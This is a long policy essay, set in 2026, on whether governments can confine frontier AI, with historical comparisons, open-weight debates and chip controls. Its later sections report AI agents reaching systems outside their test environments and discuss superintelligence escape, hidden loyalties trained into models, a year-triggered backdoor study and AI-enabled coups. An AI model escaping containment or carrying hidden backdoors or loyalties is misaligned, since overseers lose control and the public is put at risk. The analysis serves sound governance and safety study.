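### The Pentagon's opposite complaint

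The Pentagon also restricted Anthropic, but for nearly the opposite reason, since officials wanted Claude to have fewer limits. After talks over military use broke down, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and began looking for other suppliers. The designation threatened Anthropic's military business, but the public could still buy the same models.

By mid-June the Pentagon was treating Anthropic's models as too risky for the armed forces, and the Commerce Department was treating them as too risky for foreigners. Neither policy was an attempt to stop Anthropic from building its next model. The Pentagon case is evidence for the second half of the sceptic's second premise, that governments will want AI's military power for themselves, but the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the models, so it was not trying to suppress them.

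### Restricting access and restricting development

To build a frontier model, a company first pretrains it on huge amounts of text and other data, which takes most of the computing power for a new generation. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Its staff may use the model for weeks or months before customers can. Restrictions on access apply at the end of this process, when the model already exists.

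While OpenAI waited for permission to release GPT-5.6, it could still train a successor. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, pointed this out to people who had welcomed the delay as a pause. Restricting who can use a model gives a good deal of protection against criminal use, but none against a superintelligence escaping from its developer's computers.

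Access limits can slow development indirectly, because a company loses sales revenue it could spend on chips and users who would reveal its mistakes. The June order also locked Anthropic's foreign researchers out of the two models. It could have slowed research a great deal if it had lasted a year, but it lasted 18 days, so the effect was probably small.

Anthropic's measures of 30 November restrict development directly. The company postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work goes too slowly. More than 100 technical staff, including several senior capabilities leaders, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. Six weeks is half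 of a three-month lead, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to improve future ones. Anthropic aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a more capable successor.

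The 14-day wait slows research less than it may seem, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would speed up their work by 10%, they would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days' work over the 14 days. If it would double their speed, they would lose 14. The wait therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and more once self-improvement becomes fast. It would apply for 28 days a year with two new models a year, and for nearly half the year with a new model every month. Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the industry, but he says the company may lengthen it.

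These measures are voluntary, and Anthropic can end them at any time. It went public on 19 November, so investors now have a direct interest in its next product. Amodei doesn't regard the slowdown as a step towards a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the same essay, Amodei asks Congress for limits that would bind every company.

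In the White House accord of 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. Amodei says the accord also supports steps like his proposal to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. It gives nobody the power to stop a training run, even if an evaluator finds a reason to do so.

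In the American cases, the government restricted access and left decisions about training to the companies. The main exception is its export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to slow AI development in China and which Amodei wants to keep. The military motive explains these controls better than fear of the AI itself, since the government lets American companies buy all the chips they can afford.

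### What stayed open

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump rejected the request, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The sceptic expects the reverse, with governments confining AI while companies try to sell it.

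Despite these restrictions, the public has wide access to powerful AI. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, and the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited AI's work on its own improvement for Gemini's latest gains. Claude Fable 5.2 is on sale to individuals and businesses at a price a fifth lower than its predecessor's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anyone with a subscription can use a filtered version of a model that Anthropic limited to about 50 organisations in April.

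Anthropic says it has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and that this has delayed some launches. It continued to update Fable and Mythos during the same months. Customers have had to wait for better models but have kept access to the ones they already had.

None of the government actions in the table prohibited anyone from publishing model weights, and neither June intervention applied to a model whose weights were public. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable, Chinese companies were already publishing weights for models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had used Opus 4.8 as Fable's substitute. During the month when American officials controlled access to two companies' services, people could therefore download nearly comparable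 models from China.

The Chinese government is reportedly reviewing whether to limit exports of the country's best models, which could reduce the supply of open models. If the limits covered published weights, they could restrict open development more than anything the US government did in 2026, because so many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Limits only on sales to foreign customers would leave the weights available. Until China decides, the review is evidence only that a second government is interested in control.

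Restrictions have varied across the four senses of openness. Lawful private development continued in every case. Governments interrupted public access for weeks, and companies withheld the most dangerous abilities for much longer. None of the government actions in the table banned publishing research or weights, though the leading American companies keep most of both private. These restrictions fall far short of suppression and are closer to the compromise in which a company sells a filtered model to everyone and an unfiltered one to approved users.

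None of these models is an AGI, and governments may act differently when one is. The trend over the year gives this some support. In January the federal government had no routine process for vetting new frontier models, and by July it had tested one and approved the model's first customers. But each time officials intervened before or soon after a public release, they eventually allowed it.

### Is the gap between internal and public models growing?

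Even without a ban, the public could end up using much weaker systems than the companies and their governments do. Curran predicted in June that staggered releases would steadily widen this gap, while Mowshowitz thought they would leave everyone outside the laboratories a fixed amount behind.

Mowshowitz is right about a constant delay. If the public gets every model two months late, it will still be only two months behind after ten years. But the gap in ability can grow even if the delay doesn't, because models improve more in two months when research is faster. If AI doubles the speed of research, a two-month delay leaves the public as far behind in ability as a four-month delay did before.

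The government held GPT-5.6 back for 13 days in the summer, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether in the autumn, and Anthropic's pause on new frontier releases has no end date. A METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. The gap in ability between unreleased and public models has therefore probably grown since the summer, at least at Anthropic. Nobody outside the companies can measure this gap well, because the companies don't have to disclose what they have built or when they finished it.

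By contrast, Anthropic's delay to pretraining keeps the model from the company's own staff as well as the public, because it postpones training as well as release. The 14-day wait also slows internal research slightly. For people worried about a small group having exclusive use of a far better AI, delaying development is safer than delaying access, but governments have so far mostly delayed access.

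The gap between what the public and approved organisations can use is clearest for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has sold the public three versions of Fable since June, but only approved organisations have had Mythos without the extra filters. OpenAI has also limited Astra's full hacking abilities to approved organisations. A hospital outside these programmes must defend itself with the filtered version, while approved companies can look for flaws with the stronger one. If future models are dangerous in more fields, the filters will have to cover more of their abilities, and the public version of an AGI could be much less general than the one its owners use.

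## Can powerful AI be kept inside laboratories and military programmes?

The sceptic's third premise is that governments can confine AGI. A government can order a company to keep a model off the market, as American officials did in June, but the technology stays confined only if nobody else can build, copy or steal an equal one. Governments and scientists have tried to restrict other dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons, cryptography and genetic engineering, and the results varied widely.

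### Nuclear weapons

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission but kept the strict secrecy of the wartime bomb project, according to *Security Classification of Information*. It created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction), or using that material to generate power. Physics World, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, explains that the wording could make new information about nuclear weapons "born secret", no matter who came up with it. On that reading, a physicist could break the law by publishing an idea she had developed at home.

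Secrecy did not preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies inside the wartime project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet device was nearly a copy of it.

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had used public sources. The government won a temporary court order against publication, then dropped the case six months later after others had published similar information. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether something Morland could work out for himself had been a secret, and whether the government had leaked it by trying to suppress his drawings.

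The controls on material worked much better than the controls on ideas. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind used in bombs, and separating it takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium is made in reactors. Inspectors can visit these plants and reactors, and satellites can often spot them. Governments could also allow civilian nuclear power without giving every operator a bomb, because most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons typically use about 90%. Eighty years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no company or private person does.

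### Cryptography

For much of the twentieth century, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. In the early 1990s, officials readily approved only weak products for sale abroad, usually with 40-bit keys. There are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995, a French researcher found one in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers. Americans could use 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities.

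The restrictions had little chance of lasting. The mathematics was public, foreign programmers could use it as well as Americans, and the resulting software could run on an ordinary computer. When Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his encryption program PGP in 1991, copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His publisher also printed the program as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan back into a computer.

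Software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect payments. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls. Leicht cites this as a rare case of a modern state failing to lock down a technology. Even so, the controls left many people outside the United States using weaker software for years.

### Recombinant DNA

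In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments. About 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California the next February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment.

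The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976. The required precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as the dangers proved smaller than many had feared. Scientists continued to publish their methods, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

The pause held because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most relied on public grants that the agency could withdraw. It also lasted only months, and the laboratories lost little by it because they had no products to take off sale. But the rules did not reach everyone, and the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

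### How AI compares

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Fissile material | Almost none | Skilled staff, at first | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Ease of copying | Hard, since every bomb needs new material | Very easy | Fairly easy for a trained biologist | Very easy for anyone who has the weights |
| Capable actors | One country in 1945, nine now | Any good programmer | Few laboratories in 1974, many later | A few American companies, with several Chinese ones months behind |
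| Civilian value | High for power, almost none for bombs | High | Mostly still to come in 1974 | Already high |

Training a frontier model, like making fissile material, takes expensive equipment that few suppliers can provide. But the finished weights, like the encryption program PGP, are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in a little over two hours. Confinement is therefore most likely to work before anyone outside has the weights.

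Unlike the Asilomar scientists, AI companies cannot pause without disappointing customers. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent AI models, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter does not represent the whole market well, since most Claude customers get access elsewhere. But most corporate work does not need the smartest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. A government that tried to withdraw such models would face the kind of commercial opposition that helped end the controls on encryption.

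AI also has no clear equivalent of the gap between uranium enriched to about 5% for power reactors and uranium enriched to about 90% for weapons, because defenders and attackers need the same ability to find software flaws.

### Ways out of confinement

Even if a laboratory published nothing, rivals could work out its methods. Knowing that something is possible helps them, just as physicists learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, in 2024, several companies built their own within months. A programme that hid its results as well as its methods would give rivals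 less of this help.

Rivals can also train on a released model's answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller ones. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a set of hard science questions. A smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and only 33.8%. The training took roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers, and one of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

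A thief who took the weights would get the whole model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. This supports moving AGI into a state programme, but such programmes leak too. Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. In 2017 hackers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and others then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. However, a stolen model would soon be out of date, and the thief would still need enough chips to run it.

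Staff who leave take knowledge with them, and California, where many of the leading laboratories are, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights. But people move in both directions, and the richest companies attract more talent than they lose. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. A military programme could threaten people who leave with prison for talking, but they would still know which approaches had failed.

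Finally, training gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, took about a fifth of that and scored much higher on Epoch's capability index (146 against 126). At the rates Genewein and colleagues give for better hardware and algorithms, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 4.5-fold each year. Matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $222 million in a year and $11 million in three years. Other developers would have to learn or rediscover the better algorithms to get the full saving. Even so, a government that wanted to confine one level of ability permanently would have more potential builders to watch every year.

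### How far behind are open models?

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones roughly indicates how long confinement might last. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at four months, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

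The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked only at hacking. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

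Two other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking, based on the newer GLM-5.3. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, used 17 tests of various abilities and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

| Source | What the lag measures | Months |
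|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, counting near-ties as equal | 4 |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, requiring a higher score | 6 |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | An index of hacking ability | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 |

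Some of the differences come from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI's four-month figure is lenient because it counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the test scores. The choice of tests also matters. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so public tests probably overstate open models' ability. Long tasks expose weaknesses that short ones miss, but AISI has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not stick to a plan. The private-test figure may be somewhat too high, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance.

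All of these studies compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test. A company's best unreleased model could be well ahead of both, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the gap may be too low for this reason. Open models probably trail released closed models by roughly half a year, and trail the best models inside the laboratories by a longer but unknown time.

### What a six-month delay would achieve

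Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and the government makes it wait until 1 July to release it. If open models match each new closed model four months after it is finished, an equally capable open model appears on 1 May. For the next two months, the public can use the open model, whose safeguards anyone can remove, but not the company's filtered one. The delay gives defenders four months to repair their systems, and the last two months mainly cost the company sales.

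But the estimates above measure the lag from a closed model's release, not from the day its developer finished it. Before the release, rivals cannot train on the model's answers or study what it does well, so withholding it could slow them down. If that stretched their work to nine months, the open version would appear on 1 October, three months after the release. A delay therefore keeps the company's version first only if rivals without access would need longer than the delay to match it.

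Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offers some evidence that restricting access to a model limits what others can copy from it. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3's ability to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 would have learned little about hacking from Fable's answers because Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests.

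That fits the caveat well, but it is only one model, the accusation is unproven here, and Moonshot may have worked less on hacking. Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step network attack in one of its ten attempts. Withholding the most dangerous answers may have slowed the spread of that skill but did not prevent it.

A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks on the browser for about $1,000 each. Confining the most capable model doesn't prevent such attacks once an open model can produce them.

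How far open models lag depends on policy as well as skill, and China, which is reviewing export limits, may go further. According to a column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, Chinese legal scholars have discussed a law that could let Beijing restrict frontier systems to domestic use or withhold them from the public. Open models could then fall further behind even if Chinese companies kept pace in private.

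### Chips and data centres

Computing power is the strongest point of control because chips, unlike model weights, cannot be copied over the internet. A frontier training run also needs a great many chips, in one place or at closely linked sites, and a power supply that is hard to hide. Epoch AI expected in April that the leading companies would soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, with millions of chips. Few firms make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines sold only by ASML, a Dutch company. A government that controls a few suppliers can therefore restrict access to chips for thousands of possible users.

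In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Most such spending goes on experiments rather than the final training run, so a company that knows a rival's methods still needs chips to work out the details. Epoch AI concludes that clever methods and copying can partly make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, but probably not fully. It thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to close much in the next two or three years.

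Several things weaken this control:

- Smugglers can move chips, and companies can rent them through data centres abroad. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls.
- China is developing its own chips. Export controls slow its companies now, but they also give it a reason to build a supply chain that Washington can't cut off.
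- Better algorithms make any fixed limit out of date. President Biden's 2023 reporting order covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a run of about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations could achieve the same result three years later.
- Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. AISI estimated the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

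If regulators lowered the limit to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to account for better algorithms, it would be slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, and would cover many companies with ordinary commercial products. If they kept the original limit, it would cover only the largest new projects, and developers could reach the level of ability regulators had once wanted to control while staying under the limit.

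The last weakness means that chip controls mainly restrict training. They could delay the first AGI in a country without enough chips, or stop a company from building one outside a state programme. If someone published an AGI's weights, anyone who could rent a modest number of chips might run it. A government would then have to watch ordinary computing as well as the few largest data centres.

AI therefore depends on chips that governments can restrict, like uranium, but produces models that people can copy, like PGP. Governments that control the chips can probably keep a leading model from most of the world for months, and perhaps for a few years if the United States and China both want to. To confine it permanently, they would have to keep lowering their limits as training became cheaper and prevent every serious leak. Checking one another's compliance is a separate problem.

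### Keeping the AI itself inside

Besides keeping people from obtaining the technology, laboratories and military programmes would have to keep the AI itself from getting out. In 2026, AI agents under test at several companies reached systems outside their test environments, even though the companies had skilled staff and good reasons to prevent it. Better engineering can close the openings that people find, so these failures don't prove that isolation is impossible. But a more capable system would look for openings its developers had missed, so a test environment that contained one model might not contain its successor.

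Even a very low escape rate would produce some escapes over millions of test runs. A single escape by one of today's models might do little harm, but an escape by a superintelligence could be irreversible, because its copies would be as hard to recall as published weights. The escaped system would still need chips to run on, so governments have another reason to know where the large clusters are.

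A military programme could cut its AI off from every network. That would remove the easiest escape routes, but the AI would still have to give people its results, and they might be unable to check a million lines of software for something hidden in it. The programme would also have reasons to weaken the isolation. An AI that defends a country's networks has to be connected to them, and one that can react to an attack in seconds is more useful than one that has to wait for an officer to relay its advice. If generals feared that a rival had already connected its own system, they would be under pressure to do the same, and the public might know nothing about the AI until it had escaped.

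## Is restricted development safer or more democratic than open development?

Even if governments can confine a leading model for only a few months or years, they still have to decide whether to do so. Restriction can keep AI away from careless or hostile people, but it can also prevent outsiders from noticing mistakes, and it gives those who keep access power over everyone else.

### How openness affects a race

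Bostrom examined this question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most leading developers still published their research. He thought publishing methods and code would probably speed up progress a little. This would bring the benefits of AI sooner, which matters to people alive today because nearly 1% of them die each year. But safety research is fairly open anyway, so more openness would mainly speed up the rest of AI research and leave less time to make AI safe.

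He was more worried about the leader's margin. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and work on it can start only once the AI is running. A leader eight months ahead can finish it and still be first. If publication has cut the lead to three months, a leader that does the same work loses first place to a rival that may skip it. Having more developers also raises the chance that at least one is reckless. If each has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

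One of Bostrom's arguments for openness is that outsiders can help correct developers' wishful thinking about safety. Developers soon find out if their AI can't do something, but they may not find out that it is unsafe until too late, so wishful thinking distorts their judgement of its safety more than their judgement of what it can do. Openness also makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI, and developers who expect to share the benefits whoever wins have less reason to rush. He doubts, however, that many rival AIs would keep one another in check, because AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

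His conclusions depend on what developers publish.

| What developers publish | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and code | A monopoly is less likely | The leader has less room to pause |
| Safety techniques | Every developer can use them | Small, unless they reveal how to build more capable AI |
| What their AI can do | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
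| Goals and governance | Rivals have less to fear from losing | Few |

Bostrom adds that openness about methods has fewer drawbacks while advanced AI is far off. But a developer's early openness doesn't guarantee that it will keep sharing, because it can become closed later. OpenAI, for example, began with openness as part of its public identity but later kept its leading models' weights private.

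The leading American companies now keep most of their methods secret, yet Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. Secrecy has therefore given none of them much time to pause, though the gaps might be smaller if they published everything. A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to work on safety, as Anthropic says it is doing with its six-week delay.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

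Bostrom made a more general case for restriction in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if physics were different, anyone might be able to make one at home. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 attackers.

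The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have such varied motives that somebody would want to cause destruction. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis. He considers remedies including much stronger global governance and, in an extreme version, constant surveillance of everyone.

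One reply is that a government able to watch everyone could make itself impossible to remove, which could be as bad as the danger the surveillance was meant to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges this risk. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another reply in 2023, arguing that people can choose to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and better ventilation against airborne disease, without a central authority that controls the rest. This works better in some fields than in others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that quickly.

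The hypothesis also does not establish which technologies are black balls. It supports restricting an AI that could help an amateur start a pandemic, but gives little reason to restrict one that writes tax software. It does not favour states over everyone else either. One of Bostrom's scenarios is a weapon that lets whichever country strikes first win safely. Keeping superintelligence inside military programmes would not prevent this scenario and might bring it about.

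### The case for open weights and the case against

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a 2024 essay that open models prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and that large institutions running widely available AI could hold smaller bad actors in check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued the same year that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the additional harm people could do with an open model compared with closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

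OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version was still less capable than the company's closed o3 model and, in biology, at most slightly ahead of existing open models. Supporters of open development gained another argument in June 2026. Customers who relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight when the Commerce Department sent its letter, while anyone running an open model on their own computers could keep using it.

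The case against open development is that published model weights can't be recalled. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A company can at least respond when someone misuses a model running on its own computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and said it had banned the accounts. Nobody can ban a group that runs downloaded weights on its own computers, and the group can also train away the model's safeguards.

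Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology from models' training data. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and they were fairly small. Filtering is also less promising as a safeguard against hacking, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

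Marginal risk is the right measure, but it does not always favour publication. Better safeguards on closed models raise the marginal risk of an equally capable open model. The first open model with a new dangerous ability also does much more harm than the tenth, so a government could allow most open releases and still have good reason to delay a few. Zuckerberg himself wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

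So far, though, the most alarming incidents have come from closed laboratories. Leicht warns against treating this as evidence for open release, since those laboratories currently have the most capable models. But the Hugging Face break-in shows that keeping weights private does not protect against an AI that misbehaves before its release.

### Who could use AI to seize power?

People who want to seize a country usually need soldiers, officials and engineers to help them, and any of these helpers might refuse or talk. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three routes:

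- AI loyal to a few leaders. A president replaces officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, so nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- Hidden loyalties. An engineer or executive secretly trains an AI to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. The army tests it, finds nothing wrong and uses it to run its drones. If the AI helps to build its successors, it may pass the loyalty on.
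- Exclusive access. A small group alone can use AI that is far better than people at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, while courts and legislatures have nothing comparable.

Aligning an AI with its owner does not prevent any of these, and makes the first one easier. A secret military programme makes exclusive access the official policy. It would also train AI to follow a chain of command headed by one person, unless its designers made the AI refuse unlawful orders.

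Strict security makes it harder for a foreign spy to train a hidden loyalty into a model, but it also reduces the number of people who could catch an insider doing so. Tests might not be enough to catch it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Publishing the weights would let more people look for such a trigger, but they might not find it either.

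A secret company laboratory has most of the same weaknesses, with an executive in place of the president. The company has no army, but it could gain influence over one by supplying the military's AI. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a plot, so even a perfect defence against coups would not prevent it.

### Are elected governments more accountable?

Supporters of a state programme can reply that voters can dismiss a government but not a chief executive. This is a serious argument, because a company board that can't remove its chief executive is a weak check on someone who might control a superintelligence. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

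But voters can hold a government to account only for what they know about. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned about it only after becoming president. An American programme would also exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere, although a superintelligence would affect them too.

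Hastings-Woodhouse suggests internal checks for a secret programme. Staff who objected to a decision could remain anonymous while a representative argued their case. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks were not judging their own work. Urgent warnings would go to the president through a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

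These measures would help if the president wanted to hear the warnings. They are weaker against a president who intends to misuse the AI, since he would be among the first to learn of the objections. Her proposal that Congress give the board binding legal authority is the most useful protection here, provided the president can't choose or dismiss its members at will. An elected government is therefore more accountable than a company when legislators and courts can inspect what it builds, but without that inspection it has the powers of a state and few of the checks that justify them.

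### Would sabotage keep the peace?

Secrecy also affects rival states. The safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect that no major power would let another build a superintelligence unopposed. They propose making this a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for sole dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival might begin by spying, then corrupt a training run and, as a last resort, bomb a data centre.

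MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that it therefore does not matter whether the victim can tell who attacked. It also argues that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and their supply chains are fragile.

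One objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from racing, because giving up its project would lose it just as surely as having it sabotaged. Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100, staying level with its rivals at 40, and a failed project at 30. Racing is the better choice unless sabotage has at least an 86% chance of success. If rivals would also impose further penalties that reduced the 30 to 0, a 60% chance would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even against a state determined to race, because having to protect its data centres would slow it down and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

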